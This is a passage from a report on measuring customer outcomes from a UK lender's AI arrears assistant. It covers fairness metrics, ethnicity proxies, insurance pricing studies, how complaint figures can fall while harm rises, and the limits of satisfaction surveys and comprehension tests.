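Testing many groups creates the opposite danger of finding gaps that aren't real. If the lender tests 20 separate groups at the 95% level and the assistant serves all of them equally well, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look different. It makes sense to check whether a gap reappears in the next cohort before redesigning the service, unless the possible harm is too serious to delay action.

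Regulators also have to deal with small groups. The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) included 17,950 interviews, but the FCA still withholds any percentage based on fewer than 50 respondents and puts square brackets around those based on 50 to 99. This is sensible for national statistics, but a lender has obligations to every customer in a small group and can't leave them out just because the group's percentage is unreliable.

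One firm in the FCA's July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring reported all its vulnerable customers together, saying that low volumes made it hard to separate those in poor health from those with low financial resilience or a recent life event. The FCA replied that combined figures make it harder to see whether these groups have different needs or face different barriers. The firm had a real statistical difficulty, but there were better ways to deal with it.

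The firm could have pooled results across months instead of across groups of customers. At 50 customers a month, a year of data covers 600 customers and narrows the confidence interval around 62% to about 58% to 66%. But the firm would have to wait a year for the result, and if it changed its model in June, the annual figure would mix two versions.

A hierarchical model uses results from other groups to make the estimate for a small group more stable. It takes roughly a weighted average of the group's own rate and the overall rate, with more weight on the group's own rate when the group is larger. Suppose groups have typically differed from the 70% average by about five points. For a group of 50 customers with a rate of 62%, the model puts about a third of the weight on the group's own rate and estimates 67%. For a group of 400 with the same rate, it puts about 80% of the weight on the group's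 own rate and estimates 63.5%. These estimates are more accurate on average across many groups. But the model also pulls the estimate for a small group with an unusual problem towards the average, which could make a serious failure look minor.

That is a reason to review individual cases as well. If 31 of the 50 customers with a hearing loss had the good outcome, a member of staff can read the files of the other 19 in a day or two. Suppose 11 of those 19 gave up when the assistant told them to confirm their identity by telephone. The lender has then found a cause it can fix, and it doesn't need a narrower interval to justify fixing it.

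### Measures of difference between groups

The simplest measure of difference is the gap between two groups' rates of good outcomes, which is eight percentage points in the hearing-loss example. But this gap can narrow while the relative risk of a poor outcome grows. Suppose 90% of group A and 80% of group B have a good outcome before an update, and 95% and 88% do afterwards. The gap has narrowed from ten points to seven, but group B's customers were twice as likely as group A's to have a poor outcome and are now 2.4 times as likely. A firm that can choose between the two measures after seeing the results can report either progress or deterioration.

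Other measures apply to decisions a system makes along the way, such as the assistant's decision to pass someone to a human adviser. Suppose each group has 1,000 customers, and later review shows that 200 in group A and 400 in group B needed an adviser. In both groups, the assistant passes on 80% of those who need one and, by mistake, 10% of those who don't. It therefore passes on 240 people from group A and 380 from group B.

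| Measure | What it compares between groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all customers passed to an adviser | 24% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of those who need an adviser who get one | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | The same share, and also the share of those who don't need an adviser who get one | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Share of those passed to an adviser who needed one | 67% | 84% |

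The assistant is perfectly fair by two of these measures and unfair by the other two, and better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict. To pass on the same share of each group, the assistant would have to miss more people in group B who need help, or pass on more people in group A who don't. An assistant that made no mistakes would still pass on 20% of group A and 40% of group B. An assistant that does make mistakes generally cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity while the groups' needs differ.

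The lender has to choose a measure according to the harm each kind of error causes. Someone who needs an adviser and doesn't get one may end up with an unaffordable plan, whereas an unnecessary conversation takes ten minutes, so equal opportunity is probably the most useful measure here. But it depends on an accurate record of who needed help. If the reviewers tend to overlook need in group B, the assistant can overlook the same people and still score 80%.

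These measures help to locate the cause of the gap in good outcomes, but they don't replace measuring the gap itself, which is what the Duty is about. If group B does worse at six months even though the assistant passes the right people to advisers, the lender should look next at what the advisers do.

### Missing traits and the errors of proxies

All these calculations require the lender to know who belongs to which group, and often it doesn't. Few lenders have a reason to record ethnicity, and many customers do not mention a disability or a bereavement. UK data protection law also sets extra conditions for using data about health or ethnic origin.

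The most direct way to identify vulnerable customers is to ask them. FIN.'s *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* summarises an FCA review that surveyed 38 firms in September 2025. It lists as good practice assessing vulnerability at key points such as arrears, and using "tell-us-once" systems that apply a customer's adjustments to later contacts. Some firms also tracked vulnerable customers' outcomes separately. But people who are embarrassed or afraid of losing credit may not answer, and they may fare differently from those who do.

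A lender can compare its records of customer vulnerability with national figures to check whether they are plausible. The FCA estimated from its survey that 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in 2024. Of all adults, 26% had low resilience, 20% had experienced a negative life event in the past year, 17% had low capability, and 9% had poor health or a progressive condition. More than a third of the people with at least one characteristic fell into two or more of these categories. Among unemployed adults, 76% had at least one characteristic.

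If the lender has marked only 8,000 of its 100,000 customers in arrears as vulnerable, it has almost certainly missed most of the vulnerable ones. This distorts the comparison between groups as well as the count. Suppose that half of the 100,000 are vulnerable, and that 60% of them have the good outcome, against 80% of the others, a true gap of 20 points. The 8,000 marked customers have a rate of 60%, but the unmarked 92,000 include 42,000 vulnerable people, which brings their rate down to 71%. The lender therefore measures a gap of 11 points, just over half the true one, and might conclude that its service treats vulnerable people more fairly than it does.

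In an arrears cohort, however, a single vulnerable group may be too broad to be useful. Someone who has missed a loan payment may already count as having low financial resilience, so the group could include nearly everyone. Splitting it by type of need is more informative, although small numbers again become a problem.

The FCA selected addresses for the survey at random, but nearly all respondents took part online, and it acknowledges that the survey under-represents people who rarely use the internet. In 2024 it could no longer correct for this because the official data it had relied on had ended. This accounts for part of the fall in the survey's estimate of digitally excluded adults, from 7% in 2022 to 2% in 2024. People with severe health conditions are also less likely to take part. An assistant that works by text and app is likely to serve both groups badly.

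Where a firm cannot ask customers about a trait, it can use a proxy. The crudest is the customer's neighbourhood, whose ethnic mix is available from the census. An American method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), combines the neighbourhood with the customer's first name and surname. Suppose 30% of people with the customer's surname belong to group B, and members of group B are four times as likely as everyone else to live in her area. The odds that she belongs to group B are then 0.3 × 4 to 0.7, or a probability of 63%. The method adjusts this figure for her first name in the same way.

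Among customers with a 63% probability of belonging to a group, more than a third don't belong to it. Misclassifying them makes a gap in outcomes between groups look smaller if the errors are unrelated to outcomes. Suppose two groups have success rates of 74% and 64%, and the proxy is wrong about a fifth of the people it places in each. The measured rates are 72% and 66%, which shrinks the gap from ten points to six. But errors often are related to outcomes. A neighbourhood proxy is most accurate for people who live among others of the same ethnicity. If rents are also higher there, a firm using the proxy may mistake the effect of rent for an effect of ethnicity and overestimate the gap.

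### The gap in motor insurance prices

In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported that, among 18,000 people who came to it for debt help in 2021, people of colour paid on average £250 a year more for car insurance. The gap remained after the charity allowed for gender, age and income.

The charity also commissioned 649 mystery shops, in which researchers requested quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes, keeping most of their details the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher where more than half of the residents were people of colour. Citizens Advice concluded that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain the difference, though eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of four factors with much confidence. It called the gap an "ethnicity penalty" but described the research as exploratory.

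In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the insurers' trade body, the ABI, replied that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same if their other risk factors were equal. This is compatible with the mystery shopping results, because Citizens Advice had also said that everyone in an affected postcode paid the higher price. Citizens Advice estimated that 26% of people of colour in England lived in such areas, compared with 2% of white people.

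The FCA later tested the claim on insurers' own records in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. They point out that the charity's latest figure, £307 among 20,495 debt clients in 2024, does not account for claims or location. Their data came from insurers with 57% of the market and covered 6.1 million policies after cleaning. Insurers had told the FCA that they did not collect ethnicity, so the researchers matched each policy to census data for its local area, which typically has 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They had to combine all minority ethnic groups into one because some were too small to analyse separately at that level.

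Average premiums were much higher in areas with more minority ethnic residents, and so were the claims costs that insurers expected. The researchers used a hierarchical model to compare policies with similar expected costs, policy features, customer ages and urban or rural settings. In Luton, where 43% of residents were from minority ethnic backgrounds, the average premium was £627, and the adjustment reduced the price difference from almost £300 to £28. In Ipswich, where the minority share was 6%, the adjusted difference was £4. In its public summary, the FCA says that differences in risk between areas overwhelmingly explain the differences in price.

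The adjustment for expected claims matters most, because the insurers' own models produce that figure. If those models overestimated the risk in Luton, both the expected cost and the premium would be too high, and the adjustment would hide the error. To check for this, Barakov and colleagues compared expected claims with actual ones. The gap in pounds between the two was fairly constant across most areas and grew slightly in the tenth of areas with the highest share of minority ethnic residents, but as a proportion of expected cost it shrank as that share rose. This is evidence against a large bias, though the evidence is limited because 53% of the actual claims figures were missing or zero and the team could not rerun the main analysis with them. Areas with more minority ethnic residents were also under-represented in the data, and the researchers describe the study as descriptive rather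 than causal.

People in Luton pay about £300 more, which matters to anyone concerned with who can afford to drive. The £28 is the part of that difference that the insurers' expected costs and the other factors in the model don't explain, and it is more relevant to whether insurers charge some areas too much for the same risk.

The lender has to make a similar choice when it adjusts its own results. Suppose customers from one ethnic group have a success rate eight percentage points below average, and the gap almost disappears when the lender compares only people whose plans take the same share of their spare income. That would be no defence, because the assistant set the plans. The lender can reasonably adjust for circumstances that existed before its first message, such as the size of the debt. But adjusting for the assistant's own decisions may hide the unfairness the lender is looking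 for.

An area proxy is also less suitable for an assistant than for insurance prices. Neighbours with the same risk factors get the same premium, so an area average captures most of what the insurer does. But an assistant responds to what each person writes, so it might misunderstand a customer who learned English as an adult and still help her neighbour well, and an area average would hide that difference.

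### Colorado's testing rules

Colorado has tried to turn this kind of comparison into a legal test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, disability and several other traits, including through algorithms and external data such as credit scores or shopping habits. The act left the details to the state's insurance regulator.

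The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required life insurers to estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, using a method called BIFSG, and compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. Insurers could control for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and the amount of cover. If a difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have had to look for the cause. A similar test applied to premiums, with a threshold of 5% above the average.

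The insurer would run its statistical model with and without estimated race to find the cause. If the weight on any piece of external data changed, that data counted as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer had to correct the problem.

A fixed test lets a supervisor compare firms and prevents firms from choosing a measure after seeing the results. But this one could have missed large gaps in small groups and flagged data with trivial effects. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 1,000 white applicants and 80% of 20 Black applicants. The ten-point gap is twice the threshold, but it isn't statistically significant because the second group is so small, so the insurer need do nothing more. If an insurer did have to search for a cause, the draft set no minimum size for the change in a statistical model's weights that would count. Adding a variable nearly always shifts the other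 weights a little, so the insurer might have to find fault with almost every piece of external data it used.

Colorado's regulator had still not adopted a testing rule by June 2026. *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires insurers to describe the tests they carry out under the regulator's requirements, but ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the regulator reissued its guidance on 10 June and continued to excuse insurers from that part of their annual reports until it adopts a rule. The other requirements still apply, so insurers must document their models, the model versions and their checks for drift, but they do not yet have to report whether the models treat racial groups differently.

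## What complaints reveal and what they miss

A firm can define outcomes and follow cohorts only for the harms it has thought of. Complaints can reveal other harms, because customers choose what to complain about and some will describe a failure the firm did not expect. But most people who suffer harm never appear in the complaint figures, and an AI system can change how many do.

### From harm to a recorded complaint

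Harm to a customer appears in a firm's complaint records only if the customer notices it, decides to complain and finds a way to do so, and the firm records what she said.

The shop worker would probably never notice the harm in a way that would lead her to complain. She knows that she defaulted, but she may well blame herself, because she doesn't know that one more question on the form would have shown that she couldn't afford the plan. A customer has to see both that something went wrong and that the firm could have prevented it. Even if she saw both, she might not complain for fear of annoying a company she owes money to.

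The FCA's rulebook defines a complaint as "any oral or written expression of dissatisfaction, whether justified or not" about a financial service, if the person alleges actual or possible financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint" or fill in a form. Someone who types "I can't buy food because of this plan" has probably made a complaint, and the lender should record it even if the assistant apologises and changes the plan within a minute.

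A customer who is unhappy with the firm's answer, or who has not had one within the time limit, usually eight weeks, can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Parliament set it up as a free alternative to the courts. It decides individual cases on what is fair and reasonable, and can order a firm to pay compensation.

### How complaints can fall while harm rises

Suppose the lender compares the year before it introduced the arrears assistant with the year after. The table covers 100,000 customers in each year, and one row combines deciding to complain with finding a way to do so.

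| | Before the assistant | After the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suffer avoidable harm | 4% of 100,000 = 4,000 | 6% of 100,000 = 6,000 |
| Notice it | 50% = 2,000 | 40% = 2,400 |
| Complain | 20% = 400 | 10% = 240 |
| Appear in the lender's records | 90% = 360 | 80% = 192 |

Complaints fall by 47% while harm rises by 50%. A board that saw only the last row might think outcomes had improved. Before the assistant, one complaint was recorded for every 11 harmed customers, so the board might take 192 complaints to mean about 2,100 harmed customers. The true number is 6,000, because only one complaint is now recorded for every 31 harmed customers.

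Multiplying the changes in the four rates gives the overall change, 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.53. The largest single change is that the share who complain halved, but customers may be no more patient than before. If 20% of those who noticed the harm still wanted to complain, but half of them gave up because they couldn't get past the assistant, the share who complain would be the same 10%.

The example includes only complaints about avoidable harm. A real total also includes unfounded complaints, which makes it even harder to infer the amount of harm from the number of complaints.

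The lender can check the recording rate fairly easily, because it has the text of every chat. Only 240 of the 100,000 customers complained, so reading the chats of 1,000 random customers would be inefficient, as it would turn up just two or three of them. The lender would do better to have staff read chats that contain angry language or end abruptly, plus a smaller random sample to see what that search misses. No search of the chats will find customers who noticed the harm and wrote nothing, so the lender would need to survey customers or review their cases to find them.

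### The official figures

UK financial firms received 1.74 million complaints in the second half of 2025, about 5% fewer than in the first half, according to the FCA's *Aggregate complaints data 2025 H2* (2026). Firms upheld 55.5% of the complaints they closed and paid £236 million in redress. The FCA planned to publish its figures for the first half of 2026 on 22 October.

Complaint totals depend heavily on how firms keep their records. The FCA originally reported 1.87 million complaints for the second half of 2025, a rise of 0.9%. Insurance complaints had apparently risen by 10.1% to 790,329 (Jones, 2026, *Financial services complaints creep up by 0.9%*). In May 2026, after investigating an anomaly in one firm's return, the FCA cut the insurance figure to 665,370, which turned the rise into a fall of 4.6%.

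The lender may not be in the totals, since the FCA's *Complaints data* leaves out firms authorised only for consumer credit. The FCA publishes figures for an individual firm only if it reports at least 500 complaints in six months or 1,000 in a year. Outsiders might therefore be unable to see that a small lender's complaints had halved.

The ombudsman receives far fewer complaints than firms do. It received 214,600 in the year to March 2026, 30% fewer than the year before, and upheld 30% of complaints, down from 34%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026). That is roughly one case for every 17 complaints that firms reported in 2025, although the two counts cover different firms and slightly different periods. Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026)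 gives a total of 110,500 for April to September 2026, of which 74,900 were about banking and credit. The ombudsman has changed its reporting periods, so this total is not comparable with earlier half-years.

Complaint data also depends on what staff notice and record. The ombudsman identified 25% of the people who came to it in 2025/26 as vulnerable, up from 10% a year earlier. The number rose from 32,000 to 52,900 while total complaints fell. The ombudsman had been training its staff to recognise vulnerability, which is a more likely explanation than a sudden change in who was complaining.

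The FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025) replaces five complaints returns with one. The first reporting period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027, and every firm will report twice a year. Addleshaw Goddard's *Improving the complaints reporting process* describes the change as a significant increase in reporting for consumer credit firms.

Firms will have to report how many complaints came from customers they had identified as vulnerable, including those whom a system flagged without being told of the vulnerability. They will also have to report how many complaints arose because the firm failed to consider or respond to a customer's vulnerability. The second figure could be very useful for judging an arrears assistant. But both figures depend on the firm recognising vulnerability, so a lender whose assistant misses the signs may report fewer such complaints than one whose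 assistant finds them.

Even when complaints really do fall, the cause is hard to establish. The ombudsman has told members of the House of Lords that it is too early to judge whether the Duty has reduced complaints about home and travel insurance (Hughes, 2026, *FOS believes it is still 'too soon' to judge Consumer Duty impact*).

### Who complains and who stays silent

People who don't complain are difficult to study because they leave no complaint to examine. Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, used company customer records to include them. The agency can often obtain these records when it takes action against a company for deceiving its customers, and they show where the victims lived, whether or not they complained. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), Raval compared where victims lived with where complaints came from. He found fewer complaints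 per victim in areas with large Black or Hispanic populations.

Comparing how readily communities complain requires knowing how many people in each were victims. Raval's *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (2020) examined complaints per resident, which varied between communities, but that rate depends on both how often people suffer harm and how readily they complain. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 residents. In the first, 10 of 100 victims complain, and in the second, 15 of 300 do. The second town has more complaints per resident, but its victims are half as likely to complain.

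Raval's evidence is about areas rather than individuals, and mostly about companies that had broken the law. It doesn't show why people stayed silent, or that customers of a British lender would behave the same way. In Britain, the Legal Services Consumer Panel surveys people who have used a lawyer and calls dissatisfied clients who do nothing "silent sufferers". In several years, more than a third of dissatisfied clients have been in this group. People in arrears might be even less likely to complain, because they depend on the lender's goodwill.

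The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. In April 2025 the ombudsman began charging claims firms and other professional representatives to bring cases. Between July and September it received 46,300 complaints, down from 73,700 in the same months of 2024, and the Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) attributed the fall to representatives bringing fewer cases. The cases they still brought were more likely to succeed, which suggests that the charge discouraged weak complaints, though it might have discouraged some good ones too.

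The lender can compare complaints with measured outcomes for each customer group. In the earlier example, 11 customers with hearing loss gave up when the assistant told them to confirm their identity by telephone. If the complaints team uses the same telephone check, those customers can't complain either. The lender should worry more about a group with many poor outcomes and hardly any complaints than about a group with plenty of both.

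### Motor finance and the harm nobody could see

For years, many people in Britain who bought a car on credit did not know that the lender was paying the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could adjust the interest rate and earned more if it was higher. A buyer who borrows £10,000 over four years would pay about £249 a month at 9% and about £239 at 7%, a difference of roughly £450 over the whole loan. If she was charged 9%, she would not know from her monthly payment that she could have had the lower rate.

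The FCA found the problem in a review, completed in 2019, of how lenders set rates and paid commission, and it banned discretionary commission from January 2021. Complaints peaked about four years later, by which time people had learned from publicity and claims firms what to look for. The ombudsman received 21,400 complaints about motor hire purchase in 2023/24, 76,200 in 2024/25 and 37,700 in 2025/26. These figures include other problems with car loans, but the ombudsman says complaints about commission drove much of the change in its workload.

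In January 2024, the FCA paused the deadline for lenders to answer complaints about commission, after the ombudsman upheld two early cases. City AM's *Lloyds hit with highest FCA complaints as finance firms fork out £240m* gave 31 May 2026 as the end date for the pause. On 1 August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that an undisclosed commission had made one buyer's relationship with his lender unfair, but rejected broader claims. The FCA then designed compensation schemes for loans made from April 2007 to November 2024.

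Grant Thornton's *FCA motor finance redress scheme* lists three features of a loan: a discretionary commission, a commission of at least 39% of the total cost of credit and 10% of the loan, and certain ties between the lender and the broker. A loan can qualify for redress if the lender failed to disclose at least one of these adequately. The buyer could learn about them only if someone told her.

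The FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* puts the number of eligible agreements at 12.1 million and the average payment at about £830. The FCA expects 75% of eligible consumers to claim, which would bring total redress to £7.5 billion. Financial Reporter's *Tightened eligibility but higher payouts* adds £1.6 billion in other costs to firms, making the total £9.1 billion.

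These sums are still estimates. On 2 July 2026 the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, suspended parts of the scheme on terms the FCA had agreed with four challengers. The rest remained in force, according to the FCA's *PS26/3* (2026), and on 26 November the FCA published a further statement on how the scheme calculates compensation.

The FCA expects a quarter of eligible people not to claim, even after the publicity and with a free scheme. At the average payment, they would together miss out on about £2.5 billion.

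Low complaint numbers before 2021 were not evidence that the loans were fair. The lenders could have found the problem in their own records by comparing the rates they charged borrowers with similar credit histories. The arrears assistant could cause a similar harm if it waived fees for some customers but not for others in the same position. Customers wouldn't complain about missing a waiver they didn't know existed, so the lender has to compare the two groups itself.

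### How AI changes the complaint channel

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, although most firms were already using it. This is weak evidence that AI does little harm, because a customer with an unaffordable plan will complain about the plan and may not know that an AI system set it.

When a chatbot is the only way to reach a firm, it can prevent complaints. Many customers will give up if it doesn't recognise that they are complaining and gives them no option to speak to a member of staff. A firm might design it this way to improve its figures, but bad design can have the same effect unintentionally. The ombudsman warned the review that rigid or opaque automated sorting could filter out people with complex or unusual vulnerabilities. It wants the FCA to ask firms for evidence that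 their systems identify and support these customers. It also asked for clear expectations on record-keeping, ways to reach a human, and disputes in which a customer's AI agent deals with a firm's chatbot.

AI that sorts messages can also change what the firm records as a complaint. The in-app chat described earlier handles queries outside the formal complaints process. If the chat solves problems before customers become dissatisfied, fewer complaints mean better service. But if customers express dissatisfaction and the software files it as a query, the firm has only recorded fewer complaints. The same confusion arises without chatbots. When the FCA consulted on the new reporting rules, some respondents asked what to report when a firm resolves an informal complaint without logging it.

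The lender can reduce these errors if it accepts more false alarms. In the example, its software recognises 192 of the 240 customers who complain. Suppose a more sensitive setting would find 230 of them but also flag 1% of everyone else by mistake. Staff would have to read the chats of about 1,230 customers in a year to find 38 more complaints. That is around five customers each working day, a modest workload for a lender with 100,000 customers in arrears.

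It is also risky to let the AI that made a decision handle complaints about it. If the shop worker complained, the assistant might check her plan against the payslip on file, find the plan affordable and reject the complaint. The lender would then record the complaint as unfounded, and its own mistake would have lowered its uphold rate. A member of staff who asked about her current hours would be much more likely to find the error.

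Customers use AI too when they complain. The ombudsman says AI can help people organise a complaint or overcome a language barrier, and may be especially useful to those who struggle to express themselves in writing. From a small early sample, it estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of people's responses to its initial assessments. But some submissions were long and incoherent, or cited laws and past decisions that did not exist. Professional representatives had sent replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes UK public bodies struggling with a similar flood of complaints.

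AI can also discourage complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. The research found that AI was more likely to influence people not to complain than to complain. This could save time for someone with no case, but a chatbot given only the customer's side could also discourage someone with a good case.

The effect on the figures could be large in either direction. If AI tools raised the share of customers who complain from 20% to 30% in the year before the assistant, the lender would record 540 complaints instead of 360 for the same amount of harm. A lender that compares complaints before and after introducing an assistant in 2026 is also comparing periods in which its customers had different tools.

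### What complaints do well

Complaints are much better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happens. A lender can see from a rise in broken plans that something is wrong, but a customer who writes "I told it my hours had been cut and it still asked for my last payslip" points to the fault. One such message is enough reason to check the form, whatever share of customers complain.

The FCA gives an example of a small firm that used complaint themes, repeat contacts and customer feedback to find out why routine queries were turning into complaints. It found that customers weren't getting clear updates and nobody was responsible for their cases. The firm began a weekly review and assigned each unresolved query to a named member of staff. Another small firm set triggers for action based on complaint levels, repeated root causes and missed signs of vulnerability.

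The FCA's complaint rules require firms to look for recurring problems and their root causes. A firm that finds one should also consider customers who suffered the same harm but did not complain. An AI system makes this easier, because the lender can search its records for everyone who reported a change in hours and still received a plan based on an old payslip. The lender should then correct all of those plans, including those of customers who never noticed the mistake.

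Complaints can also give an earlier warning than a six-month outcome. The lender's 192 complaints a year average 16 a month, and chance alone will often move that figure by four or five. But the monthly count for a single cause can be more informative. If two complaints a month usually concern identity checks and eight arrive in the month after an update, chance would produce a count that high only about once in 900 months, so the lender should investigate without waiting for the cohort results.

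The FCA treats complaints as only part of the evidence. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA's July 2026 review of products and services described changes to communications and processes that had measurably reduced complaints or improved customer engagement. But the FCA criticised firms that relied too heavily on complaints and did not use their other data to look for risks.

If a lender rejects a complaint and the ombudsman upholds it, an independent body has reviewed the case and disagreed with the lender. This is stronger evidence than the lender's own uphold rate, which can fall because the service has improved or because the lender has become stricter with complainants.

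The ombudsman's overall uphold rate needs careful interpretation because it depends on the mix of cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reports a rate of 26% between April and June 2026, or 30% without motor finance commission cases. The ombudsman could close only some of the commission cases while legal challenges continued, and it upheld none of those it closed. These closed commission cases must have made up roughly one in eight of all closed cases, which was enough to lower the rate by four percentage points even if firms' behaviour had not changed.

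The uphold rate is also unreliable for a firm with few cases. If one in 17 of the lender's 192 complaints went to the ombudsman, it would have about 11 decisions a year. With a true uphold rate of 30%, anything from one to six upheld cases would be unsurprising. The lender would learn more from the reasons for those decisions. If the ombudsman upheld three complaints because the assistant had relied on an out-of-date payslip, the lender would know which plans to check, even though three out of 11 is slightly better than average.

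## Asking customers and reviewing their cases

A firm that waits for complaints hears only from customers who noticed a problem and reported it. It can also ask customers whether they were satisfied, test what they understood, have experts read their cases, or send in people who pose as customers.

### Satisfaction surveys

Suppose the arrears assistant asks customers to rate it out of five at the end of each chat. The shop worker would probably have given it a high score, because it was quick and polite and offered her a plan when she was worried about money. She first missed an instalment in the second month, long after the survey.

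Many customers never answer the survey. Suppose 80,000 people use the chat and 60,000 (75%) are satisfied. Of the satisfied customers, 20% answer, but only 5% of the others do, because most of them closed the chat before the question appeared. The lender receives 12,000 happy replies and 1,000 unhappy ones, and reports 92% satisfaction. The usual margin of error for 13,000 replies is about half a percentage point, but this result is wrong by 17 points, and collecting more replies the same way would not correct it. The lender would learn more by choosing a few hundred customers at random and contacting them by text, letter and phone until most had answered.

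Online surveys, like Financial Lives, also tend to miss people who rarely use the internet. The FCA's consumer survey for the Mills Review used quotas for internet ability, but people who struggle with the internet and still join an online panel are probably not typical of that group.

A good overall score can also hide poor results in the hardest cases. J.D. Power's *Bank and Credit Card Digital Platforms Show Solid Fundamentals* (2026) reports that 28% of bank and credit card app customers use virtual assistants, and that these customers are more satisfied overall. But satisfaction with the assistants drops sharply for fraud, disputes and problem resolution. These tasks are more like dealing with arrears than checking a balance is. The assistants may not explain the higher overall score, since people who already like their bank's app are more likely to try its features.

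The FCA has measured attitudes and results in the same people. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose a savings account for an invented saver. They randomly assigned participants to receive written questions and answers, the same text plus a chatbot, or only the chatbot. The annexes (FCA, 2025) give results for 9,305 UK adults. In the text-only group, 49% chose the right account out of four, and the chatbot-only group did 12 percentage points worse. Yet both chatbot groups were more likely than the text-only group to say they would use a chatbot for financial decisions in future.

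About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot, so they saw no guidance. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because even those who asked it a follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time. The chatbot could give only scripted answers to three set questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about assistants that customers can talk to freely. It is better evidence that people can like a service that leaves them worse off. This risk is probably greater with AI systems trained to please users.

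### Tests of understanding

To test comprehension, the lender could show customers a repayment plan and ask what would happen if they missed an instalment. These tests tend to overstate how well customers understand, because participants are paid to read the message and usually do, but a customer who is distracted or stressed may not.

Customers can also understand the facts and still choose badly. In the savings experiment, people given the ordinary guidance answered 85% of the questions about accounts correctly, but only 49% chose the right account. The chatbot-only group scored two percentage points lower on those questions, so a firm that tested only comprehension would have missed most of the harm.

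Another FCA experiment found that participants poorly understood the annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses the cost of a loan as a yearly rate, and how a loan's length affects its total cost. Many assumed that a low APR meant a low total cost. But a £1,000 loan costs about £310 in interest at 20% over three years, and about £150 at 30% over one year. A customer in arrears who prefers the longer plan because its rate is lower could make the same mistake.

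In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can notice that an AI decision is wrong, which is closer to what a customer needs. They showed 8,860 UK adults five credit decisions about invented applicants, warned them that the algorithm could make errors, and paid them for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful rejections. In the first wrongful rejection, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, it considered only debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

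Each participant saw one of four explanations, chosen at random. The first row of the table gives the results for people who saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, and the other rows give the difference from that group in percentage points.

| Explanation | Judged correctly, all five decisions | Spotted wrong data | Spotted reliance on one factor | Spotted missing factors | Confident they could challenge errors |
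|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used and their importance | −3 | +2 | −6 | −11 | +6 |
| Parts of both | −4 | +2 | −6 | −15 | +4 |
| Parts of both, plus the exact rule | −7 | 0 | −18 | −20 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked became more confident and, on average, worse at judging it. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule, not whether the rule was sensible, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation is better than none.

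The lender could use the same method by showing customers a plan based on an out-of-date payslip and counting how many object. This would be much more useful than asking them whether the explanation was clear.

Some firms are trying AI in place of human participants. One firm in the FCA's July 2026 review of outcomes monitoring piloted a tool that reads communications and gives each a comprehension score, a risk matrix and suggested improvements. The firm tried it on "a handful of communications" that had already been through human testing, and reported a high average match rate. The FCA suggests smaller firms could use AI similarly, as an additional challenge to support human review.

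The pilot provides very little evidence of the tool's accuracy. Even if the handful was ten messages and the tool agreed with the human testing on all of them, its true match rate could be as low as 74%. A high match rate also wouldn't show that the tool is useful. If nine of the ten messages were clear, a tool that approved everything would match on nine and miss the unclear one. The FCA doesn't report how many messages there were or how many had confused people. The messages came from the early stages of a customer journey, such as purchase and onboarding, not from arrears.

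Simpler scoring software has a mixed record. In another part of their study, Ahmed and colleagues asked FCA staff to mark language models' definitions of financial terms, then compared the marks with automated scores for readability and closeness to a reference definition. The marks and automated scores correlated little. In 21 cases, staff gave high marks to a definition that was harder to read than the human-written one, perhaps because experts care more about precision than most customers do. The researchers concluded that neither method could fully replace testing with consumers.

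### Reading a sample of cases

In a case review, an experienced employee reads a customer's file and judges whether the firm treated her well. The FCA's July review describes a firm that reopened cases with poor outcomes, corrected them, updated the customers and coached the staff responsible.

A reviewer sees only what is in the file, so he would approve the shop worker's plan on the day she agreed to it. If he reviewed it six months later, after the plan had failed, he would be more likely to spot the fault, but he might also blame the assistant for a customer's bad luck. Customers who never replied have no conversation to review.

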